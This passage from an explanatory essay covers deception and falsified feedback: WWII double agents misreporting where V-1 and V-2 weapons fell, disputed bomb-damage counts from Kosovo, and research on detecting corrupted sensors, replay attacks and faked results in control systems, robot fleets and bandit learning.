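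Heuer argues that general suspicion can make an analyst's judgment worse. An analyst who doubts all his evidence has to rely more on what he already believes. If a deceiver has been reinforcing those beliefs, the true reports will be the ones that seem suspicious. A suspicion of deception is also hard to disprove, because almost any fact can fit a clever enough plot. In November 1977, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt made a sincere offer to visit Jerusalem, but Israeli military intelligence judged that it was most likely cover for an attack.

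The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi suggested giving more weight to concrete signs of attack, such as troop movements, and less to general assumptions about what the enemy wants. He studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, and found that analysts had discounted such signs each time. Heuer thinks this may be good advice but objects that Ben-Zvi left out the occasions when analysts had rightly dismissed similar signs as maneuvers or bluff. Always following the advice would produce more false alarms, which cause problems of their own and make the next warning less credible.

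Heuer's own proposals are about how analysts reason:

- They should write down several explanations, some with deception and some without, and ask which reports would be more likely under one than another. A report that fits all of them equally well should change nobody's mind.
- They should ask what they ought to be seeing and are not. An army about to cross the sea, for instance, needs far more than five barges.
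- Somebody should have the job of arguing for a different reading of the same evidence. For very large questions, this could be a permanent staff.

Whaley also suggests that analysts plot dummy tanks and fake camps on a separate map. Analysts usually just delete a fake from the map of real forces once they identify it, but the pattern of fakes may show what the enemy wants them to believe. If all the dummy tanks are in the north, the real attack is probably coming somewhere else.

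The evidence in Heuer's article supports his diagnosis better than his remedies. Most of it comes from laboratory experiments, some of which he repeated informally in classes with intelligence analysts. He offers the remedies as suggestions and reports no trial showing that they help analysts catch more deceptions. In one experiment he cites, people remained biased even after researchers had shown them the bias and urged them to correct it. He also recommends setting earlier judgments aside and starting afresh, but admits that no experiment had shown that people can do this. A fair trial of his methods would have to include honest reports as well as planted ones, because otherwise analysts could get a perfect score by disbelieving every report.

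## Did false reports steer Germany's flying bombs and rockets?

In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs, which were small pilotless jet aircraft, at London. V-2 ballistic rockets followed in September. The launch crews could not see where either weapon landed, so to correct their aim they needed someone in London to report where earlier shots had fallen. Germany asked its spies there for these reports, but British intelligence controlled the spies.

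J. C. Masterman chaired the committee that supervised these double agents. In *The Double-Cross System* (1972), which he wrote as an internal report in 1945, he argues that their false reports made the Germans shorten the weapons' range and saved many lives. Later studies of the impact sites found little or no sign of such a change. Judging the dispute requires asking separately whether the Germans believed the reports, whether they changed their aim because of them, and whether a change of aim would show among weapons that scattered so widely.

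### How the crews corrected their aim

Neither weapon could observe its target. Gruen (1998), in *Preemptive Defense*, describes how a gyrocompass kept the V-1 on its heading while a small propeller on its nose measured the distance. After a preset number of turns, the engine stopped and the bomb dived. The V-2 could change course only while its engine was burning, and then fell like an artillery shell. The crew could correct for a miss only between shots, by comparing the reported impact point with the intended one and resetting the range.

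Colonel Wachtel, who commanded the V-1 regiment, badly wanted such reports. According to *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter of a history of the Royal Air Force, the Germans also studied the British press. Obituary notices of people killed by the bombs showed fairly accurately where the bombs had landed, until the British suppressed the notices. When Churchill told the public about the rockets in November 1944, he didn't name London as the target. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of a history of Britain's air defense, explains that he wanted to keep the Germans from judging the rockets' accuracy.

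Aerial photographs would have been the obvious way to check the agents' reports, but the Germans took none of London between January 10, 1941 and September 10, 1944, largely because British fighters intercepted the aircraft. British intelligence didn't know this, so it had to assume that a photograph might expose any agent who reported a crater that wasn't there. But if the agents told the truth, they would help the Germans aim.

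### True places, false times

R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, found a way to lie that a photograph couldn't expose. A photograph shows where a bomb fell but not when. Jones also knew that the V-1s tended to fall short. The center of the first day's impacts was near Dulwich, in southeast London. He proposed to make the Germans think that their short shots had gone long:

1. An agent picks a bomb that flew unusually far and reports correctly where it fell.
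2. He gives it the time at which a different bomb fell short.
3. The Germans match that time to a launch and conclude that the short bomb flew too far.
4. If they correct for this, they reduce the range, and later bombs fall shorter still.

Suppose one bomb falls 5 km short at three o'clock and another falls 5 km long at four. The agent reports the second bomb's location with the first bomb's time. The crew, thinking the first bomb fell 5 km long, cuts the range by 5 km, so a bomb that would have fallen 5 km short now falls 10 km short. If the agent again reports a location 10 km beyond the real one, that bomb will appear to be on target. The crew then stops correcting, like the navigator whose false fixes showed him on course.

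*Double cross*, a statistical study of the V-2 impacts, points out that Jones and Masterman remembered the V-1 plan differently. Masterman doubted that the Germans could connect a reported time with a particular flying bomb. In his account, the agents mainly exaggerated the number of bombs in the north and west and said as little as possible about those in the south and east. He considered timing vital only for the V-2, because the Germans could calculate accurately when each rocket would land. For the rockets, the agents reported real impacts in central London but gave the times of shots that had fallen 8 to 13 km short. The Germans would therefore think that the settings for the short shots were the right ones to use again.

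The Germans also trusted a source the British didn't control, code-named Ostro, whose reports were almost entirely false but didn't follow the British plan. British intelligence plotted Ostro's reports on a map, worked out the average impact point they implied, and had its own agents send reports that would move the overall average to the desired place. For example, if ten of Ostro's reports put the average 6 km too far west, twenty reports averaging 3 km too far east would correct it.

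Rover, one of the most useful agents for deceiving the Germans about the rockets, was a Polish sailor whom they had trained as a spy and who gave himself up to the British. The Germans ignored his first messages, so the British sent him back to the Polish navy. When the Germans then started calling him, a British radio operator replied in his place, imitating his style. After that operator fell ill and died, a second one imitated the first and explained the long silence by saying that a truck had knocked Rover down in the blackout. The British could take risks with Rover because he had no connection with the other agents. If a bold lie exposed him, the Germans would have no particular reason to suspect the rest.

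The V-1 plan also met resistance in London because it meant steering bombs away from some people and toward others. The military chiefs argued that the bombs had to fall somewhere, and that it was better for them to fall where fewer people lived. The Cabinet didn't want that responsibility and rejected the plan. The Cabinet relented only in mid-August, shortly before Wachtel's last ramps in France stopped firing on September 1.

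### Did the Germans believe the reports?

False reports probably did steer the flying bombs and rockets. A captured German map, drawn from two weeks of agents' reports, put the average impact point near Charing Cross in central London, where the British wanted the Germans to think it was.

A second captured map, which Jones described, is more revealing. The Germans had fitted a few V-1s with radio transmitters and tracked them by taking bearings on the signal. The bearings correctly showed that the bombs were falling short, but the agents reported that they were going too far. According to a comment written on the map, the agents were particularly reliable, so something must be wrong with the radio method.

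The deception survived this check even though British intelligence had not known about the transmitters. The transmitters gave the Germans genuine data, but the Germans distrusted it and judged it by the agents' reports. They had some reason to trust the agents, who had sent them true information for years to build that trust.

### Did they change their aim?

The evidence mostly suggests that false reports did not steer the V-1s. *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)* reconstructs the impacts from British wartime records. For 2,111 bombs that fell between June 22 and August 31, the average impact point was in Dulwich, 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge, the presumed target. Jones had named the same suburb after only one day. The bombs were already falling to the south before any agent's report could have affected them. In the first heavy attack, on June 15 and 16, more than two-thirds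 of those that reached Greater London fell south of the Thames, according to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the air defense history.

Evans and Delaney conclude that deception did not significantly change where the V-1s fell. They cite German missile officers who said they never changed their aiming points during the campaign. A guidance error alone could explain the 5.6 km offset, which is less than 3% of the roughly 200 km the bombs flew. But nobody has found a German document that defines the target, so the Germans may have been aiming somewhere south of Tower Bridge.

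But in August the British wanted the average to stay in the same place. The Cabinet finally allowed them to confirm the enemy's belief that he had "no need to lengthen his range". Without the agents, the Germans might have trusted the radio bearings, added a few kilometers and hit the more crowded districts north of the river. The officers' testimony fits this explanation, since a crew that thinks it is on target has no reason to change its aim, but it fits equally well if the crew never read the reports. It was also difficult to show that deception had worked in Norway, because the German troops the British wanted to hold in place would have stayed anyway.

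Masterman made a stronger claim about the V-2. He wrote that from January 20 to February 17, 1945, the average impact point moved east by about two miles a week and ended well outside London. The rockets came from around The Hague, east-northeast of London, so a shorter range would move the impacts roughly east. MI5, the British security service, reported to Churchill that it could attribute the shift to its agents "with some certainty".

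That certainty seems to have come from where the weapons landed. Masterman says the deception succeeded "if we may judge by results", and he cites no German order to reduce the range. General Walter Dornberger, who directed the rocket's development, wrote after the war that most intelligence arrived too late to help correct the aim. If he was right, the delay kept most reports, true or false, from affecting the aim.

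Accuracy also changed for reasons unrelated to spies. *The Long-Range Rocket* attributes an improvement in late October to growing experience. Many rockets corroded in storage until the Germans began to fire them within three or four days of leaving the factory. Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defenses, noted in The Gazette that many rockets misfired and that different units used different methods. In December about a third of the rockets that reached Britain fell in Greater London. The share rose to half in January, yet that was the month for which MI5 first told Churchill that the false reports seemed to be working.

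### Could a correction show through the scatter?

*Double cross* tested Masterman's claim against the locations and dates of 1,115 V-2 impacts. It used geographic profiling, a method that police developed to estimate where a serial offender lives from the locations of his crimes. The model doesn't require the number of targets as an input. It sorts the impacts into clusters, estimates the center of each cluster, sorts the impacts again using those centers, and repeats this many thousands of times.

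The rockets were very inaccurate. Their scatter around each center had a standard deviation of about 10 km in each direction, so only 39% fell within 10 km of it and 99% within 30 km. The first two rockets to reach England landed 16 seconds and about 25 km apart.

The study then calculated the average impact point for every 14-day period of the campaign. The average moved a long way east when all impacts were included, but showed no clear eastward movement when the study used only the cluster around London or only impacts within Greater London. Shifts as large as the one Masterman described happened in other directions at other times.

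*Double cross* goes too far in concluding that the scatter was too large for the deception to have any measurable effect. The average impact point varies much less than individual impacts do. The London cluster contained 679 rockets over about 29 weeks, or roughly 24 a week. The average of 24 impacts has a typical error of 10/√24, or about 2 km, along the east-west line, and the difference between two such averages has a typical error of about 3 km. Chance could therefore easily produce a two-mile (3.2 km) shift from one week to the next. But if the shift was real, the average for the fourth week of Masterman's period should have been nearly 10 km east of the average for the first. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so it should show in the data.

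The study's greater weakness is that both of its London measures left out data. It calculated no London average for periods when the model found no center within 10 km of Tower Bridge, and its other London measure ignored everything outside the city limits. Masterman claimed that the average had ended up outside those limits. If he had been right, both measures would have discarded some of the evidence.

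The study also treats Southend and Canvey Island, on the coast east of London, as separate targets. But according to *The Long-Range Rocket*, Hitler ordered on October 12 that only London and Antwerp be targeted. If the crews obeyed, a rocket that landed at Southend in February was probably aimed at London and fell short. Including every stray would cause the opposite error, because a rocket with a faulty engine also falls short, whatever range the crew set. British analysts of the V-1 avoided this by ignoring bombs that landed more than 48 km from central London, and the same rule would be a sensible compromise for the V-2.

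Over the whole campaign, the center of the London cluster was about 10 km east-northeast of Tower Bridge, on the side facing The Hague. With 679 rockets, that offset can't be chance. *Double cross* considers it unlikely that the deception could have worked from the first rocket to the last. A built-in tendency to fall short, like the V-1's, would also explain the offset. One hint of a later change is that the average position of forty rockets from late October and early November was in Poplar, only a few kilometers east of Tower Bridge, so others must have fallen further out. But the crews had just become more accurate, so this may have been an unusually good stretch.

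Masterman's claim is therefore doubtful, though the study hasn't refuted it. The best test would be to compare the weekly range settings in German records with the agents' messages. If the crews cut the range soon after a batch of false reports, the deception worked, even if the rockets were too inaccurate for anyone in London to notice the change.

### How many lives?

Christopher Andrew, MI5's authorized historian, suggests that another 1,300 people would have died and 10,000 more been injured without the deception. Masterman describes how one such estimate came about. A scientific expert calculated how many more people would have died if the average impact point had been five miles further west each week. He knew nothing about the double agents and supposed that the Germans had miscalculated. His figure estimates how many deaths were avoided because the rockets fell short, but the agents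 can be credited with it only if their reports, rather than a technical fault, were the cause.

The gain was probably real but moderate. Suppose London was a circle with a radius of 24 km, about the size of the wartime civil defense region, and the rockets scattered by 10 km around their average point. If that point were at the center, about 94% of them would hit the city. Moving it five miles (8 km) to one side would lower this to about 89%, and the share that hit the crowded area within 10 km of the center would fall from about 39% to 31%. Because the target was so large, even good feedback couldn't have improved the results very much, which also limits how much harm false feedback could do.

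### Counting what a strike has hit

Battle damage assessment is the military term for working out what an attack has destroyed. In 1944 the Allies had the photographs that the Germans lacked, but they still misjudged the results of bombing the V-1 organization, because a photograph could show that a building was in ruins but not that the Germans no longer needed it. By the end of May the Allies had destroyed 103 of 140 launching sites of the original type, but Wachtel was already building simpler ramps that were harder to find. After the V-1 attacks began, heavy bombers spent several days hitting "supply sites" that the Germans weren't using. The Germans kept their flying bombs in underground depots elsewhere.

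The Kosovo war of 1999 led to a long dispute of this kind. For 78 days NATO bombed Yugoslav forces, mostly from high altitude, and had no troops on the ground to inspect the results. The Yugoslav army hid its vehicles and put out decoys, including fake guns made of logs and old truck wheels. When the bombing ended, the Pentagon estimated how much equipment had been destroyed. NATO published lower figures in September, after a review that compared pilots' reports with other evidence and removed known decoys and double counts. In May 2000 Newsweek published much lower figures, which it attributed to a suppressed US Air Force report by investigators who had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter.

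| Equipment | Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO review, September 1999 | Found on the ground, according to Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armored personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

NATO and the Pentagon stood by the September figures. They argued that the investigators had counted only the wrecks they could find, and that the Yugoslavs had had time to tow damaged vehicles away. The objection is fair, since a tank can be out of action without leaving a wreck, but it would have to account for a large gap. The September figure is more than six times the number found for tanks, and more than nineteen times for artillery and mortars.

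Decoys may not explain the whole gap. As with the kill claims in Korea, two pilots may report the same vehicle, or one may see an explosion and assume the target is destroyed. Decoys add to these errors because a hit on one can look like a success from the air. The pilot then moves on to another target, and the real gun, hidden nearby, is safer than before.

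## When can an agent detect or outvote false readings?

An agent with several sources can outvote the false ones if enough of the others are uncorrupted. Suppose five gauges measure the pressure in one pipe, and an opponent has corrupted two of them. The other three still agree, so the agent can trust them and ignore the corrupted two. If the opponent corrupts three and makes them agree, the majority reading is false.

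An agent needs fewer accurate gauges to detect false readings than to correct them. If an opponent falsifies four of five gauges, the fifth still gives a different reading, so the agent knows that something is wrong, though a vote would give it the wrong answer. Only an opponent who controls all five can prevent detection.

Honest gauges rarely agree exactly, so an agent might take the median, the middle reading of the five. If the three honest gauges read 99, 100 and 102, two false ones can push the median to 99 or 102 but no further. The average is much easier to move, since a single false reading of 600 among four honest readings of 100 raises it to 200.

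### Two spare sensors for every liar

Most machines have sensors for different quantities, so the agent can't simply count votes. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the general condition for recovering the true state of a system that follows known linear equations. The state is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. If an opponent has corrupted q sensors and the agent doesn't know which, the agent can recover the true state only if it could still work out the state after losing any 2q sensors.

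The factor of two comes from an ambiguity. Suppose two different states, X and Y, would look the same without some 2q of the sensors. If half of those 2q sensors give the readings for X and the other half give the readings for Y, then either the state is X and the second half's readings are false, or it is Y and the first half's are. Both explanations require q false sensors and fit the remaining readings, so the agent can't tell which state is the true one. With five gauges, the agent can tolerate two false ones, because any one gauge is enough to read the pressure after it loses the other four. In general, the agent can be sure of the state only if fewer than half the sensors are false.

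Engineers call a system observable if someone who knows its equations and the commands sent to it can work out its state from sensor readings over time. A position sensor makes a car observable, since two position readings a second apart also give its speed. A speedometer alone isn't enough, because its readings can be used to work out how far the car has gone but not where it started.

An agent with many sensors can therefore be less secure than it seems. If a car has ten speedometers and one position sensor, an opponent can falsify its position by corrupting only the position sensor. With three position sensors, the car can tolerate one corrupted sensor, because it still has at least one position sensor after losing any two sensors.

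Identifying the corrupted sensors can also take a lot of computing. If nine of twenty sensors may be corrupted, there are 167,960 possible sets of nine, and the number grows quickly with more sensors. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster method adapted from error correction. Their result assumes that the same sensors stay corrupted throughout. An opponent who can switch sensors may eventually falsify some readings from all of them.

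### Independent channels

The condition counts sensors, but an opponent may be able to corrupt several at once. Suppose he has a 10% chance of getting into any one gauge. If he has to break into each separately, and the attempts are independent, he corrupts three or more of the five only about 0.9% of the time. If all five send their readings through one computer, and he has a 10% chance of getting into that, he can corrupt all five 10% of the time. The agent should count independent channels, meaning sources that the opponent can't corrupt by corrupting the others. Germany's spies in London were not independent channels, because British intelligence controlled them.

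Encryption makes it harder to tamper with a message on its way to the agent but doesn't protect the sensor itself. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) gives the example of an attacker who heats the air around a thermometer. The thermometer then sends a wrong temperature with a valid digital signature. Five thermometers on the same wall would all be wrong. A sensor somewhere else, or one that infers the temperature from something other than the air near that wall, would be harder to fool at the same time.

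Accidental failure rates are a poor guide to whether sensors are independent under attack. Two sensors may almost never fail on the same day and still run the same software, which gives an opponent a single way to compromise both.

### Lies that break the physics

An agent with only one gauge can detect some false readings if it has a model of the system. If a pump can add at most 10 liters a minute to a tank that has no other inlet, a gauge reading that rises by 30 liters in one minute is wrong.

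Automatic detectors make the same comparison with some statistics added. Weerakkody and colleagues describe a common one, which predicts each reading from the model and the commands, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. It squares these differences, scales them by the normal amount of noise, adds up the last ten or so, and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold. This often works well against broken sensors, because their errors aren't designed to look like normal readings.

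A detector that compares readings with a model of the system can't catch false readings that fit the model. Suppose the model predicts that a pump at half power adds 5 liters to a tank every minute. If the gauge shows that increase, the detector raises no alarm, even if the opponent has opened a valve and the tank is almost empty. An opponent who knows the model's equations can calculate such readings. In some machines he doesn't have to falsify anything, because he can choose disturbances whose effects cancel out at every sensor while they build up somewhere else.

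### Replayed readings and Stuxnet

An opponent who doesn't know the equations can still get past such a detector with a replay attack. Stuxnet, malware that attacked centrifuges at uranium enrichment plants in Iran, partly relied on one, showing operators recordings of normal readings while it interfered with the machines. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares the method to intruders playing back old security camera footage.

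The recording obeys the physics because the machine really produced it. The old readings also may not clash with the controller's current commands. The controller computes its commands from the readings, so when it receives old readings, it starts to send commands close to the old ones.

Whether the remaining mismatch fades depends on the controller and the software that estimates the state. If each reading multiplies the mismatch by 0.8, a mismatch of 10 shrinks to about 1 after ten readings. The standard detector then raises an alarm no more often than on a normal day, and *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls it completely useless in this case. If each reading multiplies the mismatch by 1.2, the same mismatch grows to about 62 after ten readings, and the detector can catch a long replay. Designers can't rely on this growth, because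 they normally want a controller that makes small mismatches die out.

### A small random signal

An agent can detect replayed readings by doing something the recording can't contain. A person who suspects that a video call is a recording can ask the caller to hold up four fingers. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a version for machines, and Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli developed it for industrial control systems in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014). The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands and checks that the signal's effect appears in the readings. Replayed readings contain the effect of an earlier signal, which doesn't match the current one.

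With genuine hourly fixes, the drifting boat is about 1 km from its line at each fix. Suppose the navigator also tosses a coin every hour to decide whether to steer an extra 0.2 km east or west. At the next fix, he records the boat's distance from the line as positive if the boat is on the side the coin chose and negative otherwise. The drift cancels out over time, so these distances average +0.2 km if the fixes are genuine and zero if they are replayed, because replayed fixes don't depend on today's coin tosses.

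After 400 hours the average has a typical error of 1/√400, or 0.05 km. If the navigator treats an average below 0.1 km as a sign of replay, he will be wrong about 2% of the time, whether the fixes are genuine or replayed. This method makes his steering slightly worse, raising the average squared error from 1 to 1.04.

Doubling the signal cuts the wait to a quarter but quadruples the squared error it adds. With an extra 0.4 km, the navigator needs only 100 readings for the same accuracy, but the squared error rises by 16%. A boat with hourly fixes still needs more than four days to collect 100 readings. A machine that takes 100 readings a second could complete the slower test, with the weaker signal, in four seconds.

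Weerakkody and colleagues tried the method in a simulation of four connected water tanks with two pumps and two level sensors, averaging over 1,000 runs. They demonstrated it with a signal that raised the controller's penalty score, which counts both errors and effort, by 30%, and also compared signals that raised the score by 10% to 100%. In the 30% example, they accepted a false alarm in 5% of normal checks. A plant that checked every ten seconds would then have about 430 false alarms a day, and its staff might soon start to ignore them.

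Later work has looked for ways to detect attacks with less loss of performance, but some loss remains. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) treats the random signal as a disturbance that inevitably makes control worse, and calculates a limit on the loss for nonlinear systems. In the standard linear theory, the best control rule stays the same however strong the added signal is, so the loss is easy to calculate. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) takes a first step toward the same calculation for controllers that give extra weight to the risk of bad outcomes.

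### Opponents who know more

The random signal exposes a replay only if the opponent can't see it. If he can read the controller's commands and knows the system's equations, he can calculate how the signal should affect the readings and add that effect to his false ones.

An opponent can let the genuine readings through but change them slightly, for example by shifting every fix of a boat's position 3 km east. If the boat makes random movements to test the fixes, those movements still show up, so a navigator who checks for them finds nothing wrong. Weerakkody and colleagues confirm that random signals fail against attacks in which the error in the readings doesn't depend on what the controller does.

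One defense for a system of water tanks is to attach extra machinery with its own sensors. The machinery responds to the same pumps and water levels, but its response changes at every step according to a secret sequence. An opponent who disturbs the tanks also disturbs the machinery, and can't calculate what its sensors should show without knowing the sequence.

In a simulation, Weerakkody and colleagues let an opponent add a constant voltage to the pumps and subtract the effect from every reading. He changed the water levels significantly without being detected when he knew the secret sequence, but the alarm easily detected him when he knew only the statistical rule that generated it. The defense therefore requires protecting one secret instead of all the sensors. That is probably an improvement, but it won't help against an insider who has the sequence.

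### Taxis that lie about where they are

A planner that relies on reports from many robots has to decide which robots to keep using. In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) simulated a fleet of self-driving taxis in the center of San Francisco, with demand based on real taxi records. The map had 1,026 intersections, and each run covered two days in one-minute steps. A central planner sent 35 honest taxis to passengers based on the positions the taxis reported.

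A hostile taxi falsely reports that it is at a waiting passenger's location, so the planner assigns it the passenger, but it never picks anyone up. It prefers passengers whom an honest taxi was about to reach. Without a defense, one such taxi was enough to destabilize the fleet.

The paper uses "destabilize" to mean that its measure of cost grows forever. That measure includes every ride canceled since the start, so even one extra cancellation an hour would be enough. The result shows that a single liar causes lasting harm, but not that the taxi service collapses. The fleet also had no spare honest taxis, since 35 was the smallest number the study treated as stable.

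The defense uses two kinds of evidence. It compares each taxi's reported position with an independent reference, averaging the result over 67 minutes, and it tracks what happens to passengers. A taxi gains credit for a pickup and loses credit when a ride assigned to it expires or when it should have reached a passenger and didn't. If either kind of evidence is bad enough, the planner permanently removes the taxi. Until then, the planner gives a suspect taxi full weight and keeps assigning it passengers like any other.

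The position check caught large lies fairly early but had trouble with small ones. The pickup record took longer but didn't depend on the size of the lie. Using both produced the lowest cost and left the fewest liars in the fleet. The pickup record alone never removed an honest taxi in that comparison.

Removing the liars didn't always repair the damage. Some of the planners simulated the next 10 to 30 minutes before assigning a taxi. Until the defense found the liars, these simulations included taxis that would never arrive, and the planners could do worse than a simple rule that matched taxis to passengers. After the removals, a planner that looked 10 minutes ahead could still fail to recover from the backlog, while planners with longer horizons did better. In a further test with one liar and 49 honest taxis, 40% more honest taxis than in the original fleet, a planner with a 30-minute horizon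 beat the simple rule again.

Two assumptions make the defense look stronger than it may be. The independent reference in the simulation was the taxi's true position, which a real planner wouldn't have. The planner would need another source, which the opponent might also attack. The hostile taxis also never served anyone. With the study's settings, a taxi that has never made a pickup can be removed only after at least 32 penalties. Each passenger it serves raises that number by nine, so a hostile taxi that picked up one passenger for every eight it failed could stay in the fleet indefinitely if the errors in its reported positions were small enough. Francos and colleagues leave hostile taxis that mix good and bad service to future work.

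### Planning for several threats at once

An agent that can't tell which of several possibilities is true can choose actions that are acceptable under all of them, then drop the possibilities that no longer fit its observations. Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, simulated a surveillance aircraft that moves among 12 locations, each hiding one of three types of threat. Three of the aircraft's four sensor modes each suit one type of threat, and the fourth is the safest choice when the type is unknown.

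The planner starts by assuming the worst of the three types at every location. After each observation it updates the probability of each type there. It drops a type that has become very unlikely, and once one type is likely enough it commits to that one. Choi and Li compared it with a planner that always acts on its best guess and with one that prepares for the worst case throughout. They ran each planner 100 times, first with simple threat models and then with messier ones that are harder to tell apart. An exposure means that the threat detected or otherwise compromised the aircraft:

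| Planner | Exposures, simple threats | Total score, simple threats | Exposures, messier threats | Total score, messier threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows the possibilities | 39 | 9,861 | 77 | 4,417 |
| Acts on its best guess | 241 | −7,782 | 109 | −154 |
| Always assumes the worst | 90 | 191 | 88 | −1,998 |

The narrowing planner had fewer exposures than the worst-case planner, even though the worst-case planner was always cautious. The worst-case planner used the fourth sensing mode every time, which still carried some risk. The two planners had about as many exposures as each other for the first 500 of 2,000 steps. By then the narrowing planner had identified most of the threats and could pick a mode that was both safer and more informative. With the messier threats, it learned more slowly and had only slightly fewer exposures than the worst-case planner.

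The total score depends on the penalty for each exposure. In the simple case, the best-guess planner gathered about 15% more information than the narrowing planner. Counting only information and exposures, it would have scored higher if the penalty had been less than about 4.4 points of information per exposure, but the experiment used 50. The lower penalty might be realistic for a cheap drone, and the best-guess planner could then be the better choice.

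The threats in these experiments also followed fixed probabilities and didn't respond to the aircraft, so they weren't opponents in the full sense. Suppose the planner starts with equal belief in all three types, then makes an observation ten times as likely under the first type as under either of the others. Its belief in the first type rises to 83%, and a second such observation raises it to 98%. If the planner commits at 95%, an opponent who can stage two such observations can make a dangerous site pass for a harmless one.

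The planner wouldn't recover from this mistake, because a type it has dropped never returns to the list. It also doesn't count its own exposures as evidence, so the threat could detect the aircraft repeatedly without changing the planner's beliefs. An obvious repair against an opponent who changes his behavior would be to let dropped types return, but the planner would then have to stay somewhat cautious forever and would lose part of the advantage shown in the table.

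### What checking costs

To outvote false readings from gauges that measure the same quantity, the defender needs more than twice as many gauges as the opponent can corrupt. The defender may be able to afford that many pressure gauges but not that many satellites. Caution also reduced the information collected in the simple experiment, where the worst-case planner gathered only a quarter as much as the planner that narrowed the possibilities.

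The time a check takes is its hardest drawback to judge, because the effect depends on the opponent. The bombardier hits with probability 0.5 when the ship can make one move before the bomb lands. Suppose that some of his sightings are decoys, that a bomb aimed at a decoy always misses, and that he can wait for another sighting if a check exposes a false one. A check that takes as long as one move of the ship raises his lag from one move to two and lowers his chance of a hit to 0.382, so he should check only if more than about 24% of his sightings are false. If the ship can make three moves during the check, the lag rises to four and his chance falls to at most 0.237, so he should check only if more than half of his sightings are false.

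An opponent that changes its identity often enough can also escape a check. In the taxi study, the position check needs 67 minutes of evidence before it can remove a vehicle, and Francos and colleagues assume that no taxi can change its identity. If a liar came back under a new name every hour, the check would never have enough evidence to remove it.

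## Can an agent learn to beat an opponent who shapes its feedback?

An agent that faces the same choice many times can learn to do well even if its results arrive late or an opponent fakes some of them. No learning method can guarantee good results against an opponent who remembers everything the agent does and reacts to it. Programs now beat the best humans at several games that involve bluffing, although the conditions of those games favor learning. In Go, where nothing is hidden, superhuman programs have lost to tricks that an amateur would see through.

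### Regret

Suppose a supply officer sends out convoys one at a time, each over one of four roads. He learns whether each convoy got through, but not what would have happened on the other three roads. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine.

Regret measures how much worse a learner did than the best fixed choice would have done. If 700 of 1,000 convoys arrived and 760 would have arrived over the best single road, the regret is 60, or 0.06 per convoy. Learning works if the regret per convoy shrinks toward zero as the number of convoys grows.

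The average regret per convoy can shrink even if an enemy plans every ambush in advance to make the officer's task as hard as possible. The officer has to choose partly at random, because an enemy who could predict every choice could ambush every convoy. With K roads and T convoys, a good method's total regret grows roughly like √(KT). For four roads, that is about 200 after 10,000 convoys and 2,000 after a million, so the average falls from 0.02 to 0.002. These figures and the similar ones below leave out constant factors and logarithms, so they show how regret grows rather than its exact size.

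### Late results

If every result arrives d convoys late, the officer could employ d + 1 assistants who take turns. By the time an assistant's next turn comes, his last result has arrived, so he can learn as if there were no delay. With four roads, 10,000 convoys and a delay of 96, each of the 97 assistants handles about 103 convoys and has a regret of about 20. Their total regret is nearly 2,000, about ten times what the officer's would be without delay.

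The assistants waste information because they don't share what they learn. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) proves that a single learner who uses every result as it arrives can reduce regret to about √((K + d)T), and that no method can do much better. In the example, that regret is about 1,000, or 0.1 per convoy. After a million convoys the average falls to about 0.01, so a fixed delay slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

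An opponent can also obscure which choice caused which result. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2021) studies an opponent who spreads the loss from each choice over the next d rounds, so the learner sees only the total for each round. With K choices and T rounds, the best possible regret is about √((d + 1)KT), the same as for the assistants who never talk to one another. The average regret per round therefore still approaches zero as T grows.

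Delays stop learning when they grow with the length of the campaign. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, 2019) proves a regret bound of about √((KT + D) ln K) for delays that vary, where D is the sum of all the delays. If the enemy holds back every report until the last of 10,000 convoys has left, D is about 50 million and the bound exceeds 8,000, which guarantees almost nothing. If he holds back only a few reports for that long, the learner can ignore them, and each one adds at most 1 to the regret.

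Low regret is a modest goal, because it only means the learner did nearly as well as the best fixed choice. A bombardier with a lag of two moves can have no regret and still miss 62% of the time, since no fixed aiming rule does better against a captain who randomizes well. With fresh information he would have hit every time, but regret doesn't include the hits he lost to the delay.

### Faked results

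Falsified feedback does the most harm to a learner who commits to a choice early. Suppose an officer can send convoys by road A, where 60% get through, or road B, where 50% do. He tries each road 500 times and then keeps to the one that looks better. During the trial, an opponent falsifies the reports so that 100 of A's 300 successes appear as failures. A now appears to succeed 40% of the time, so the officer chooses B. He never discovers the mistake because he never uses A again. Over 100,000 convoys, he loses almost 10,000 more than if he had always used A, or about 100 for each falsified report.

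*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) is motivated by a commercial version of this problem. A competitor's software can trigger an advertisement repeatedly without clicking on it, until the platform rates the ad as unpopular. In the paper's model, each option has fixed odds, and the opponent sees every result before the learner does and may change it. The opponent knows how likely the learner is to pick each option but not which one it will pick this time. The total size of the changes is C, which is 100 in the convoy example.

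Their remedy runs several learners side by side, some quick and some slow. A slow learner handles only a small, randomly chosen share of the rounds, so it receives only a small share of the fakes. If it handles one round in a hundred, about one of the 100 fakes reaches it. It takes longer to reach a conclusion, but it can then override the quick learners.

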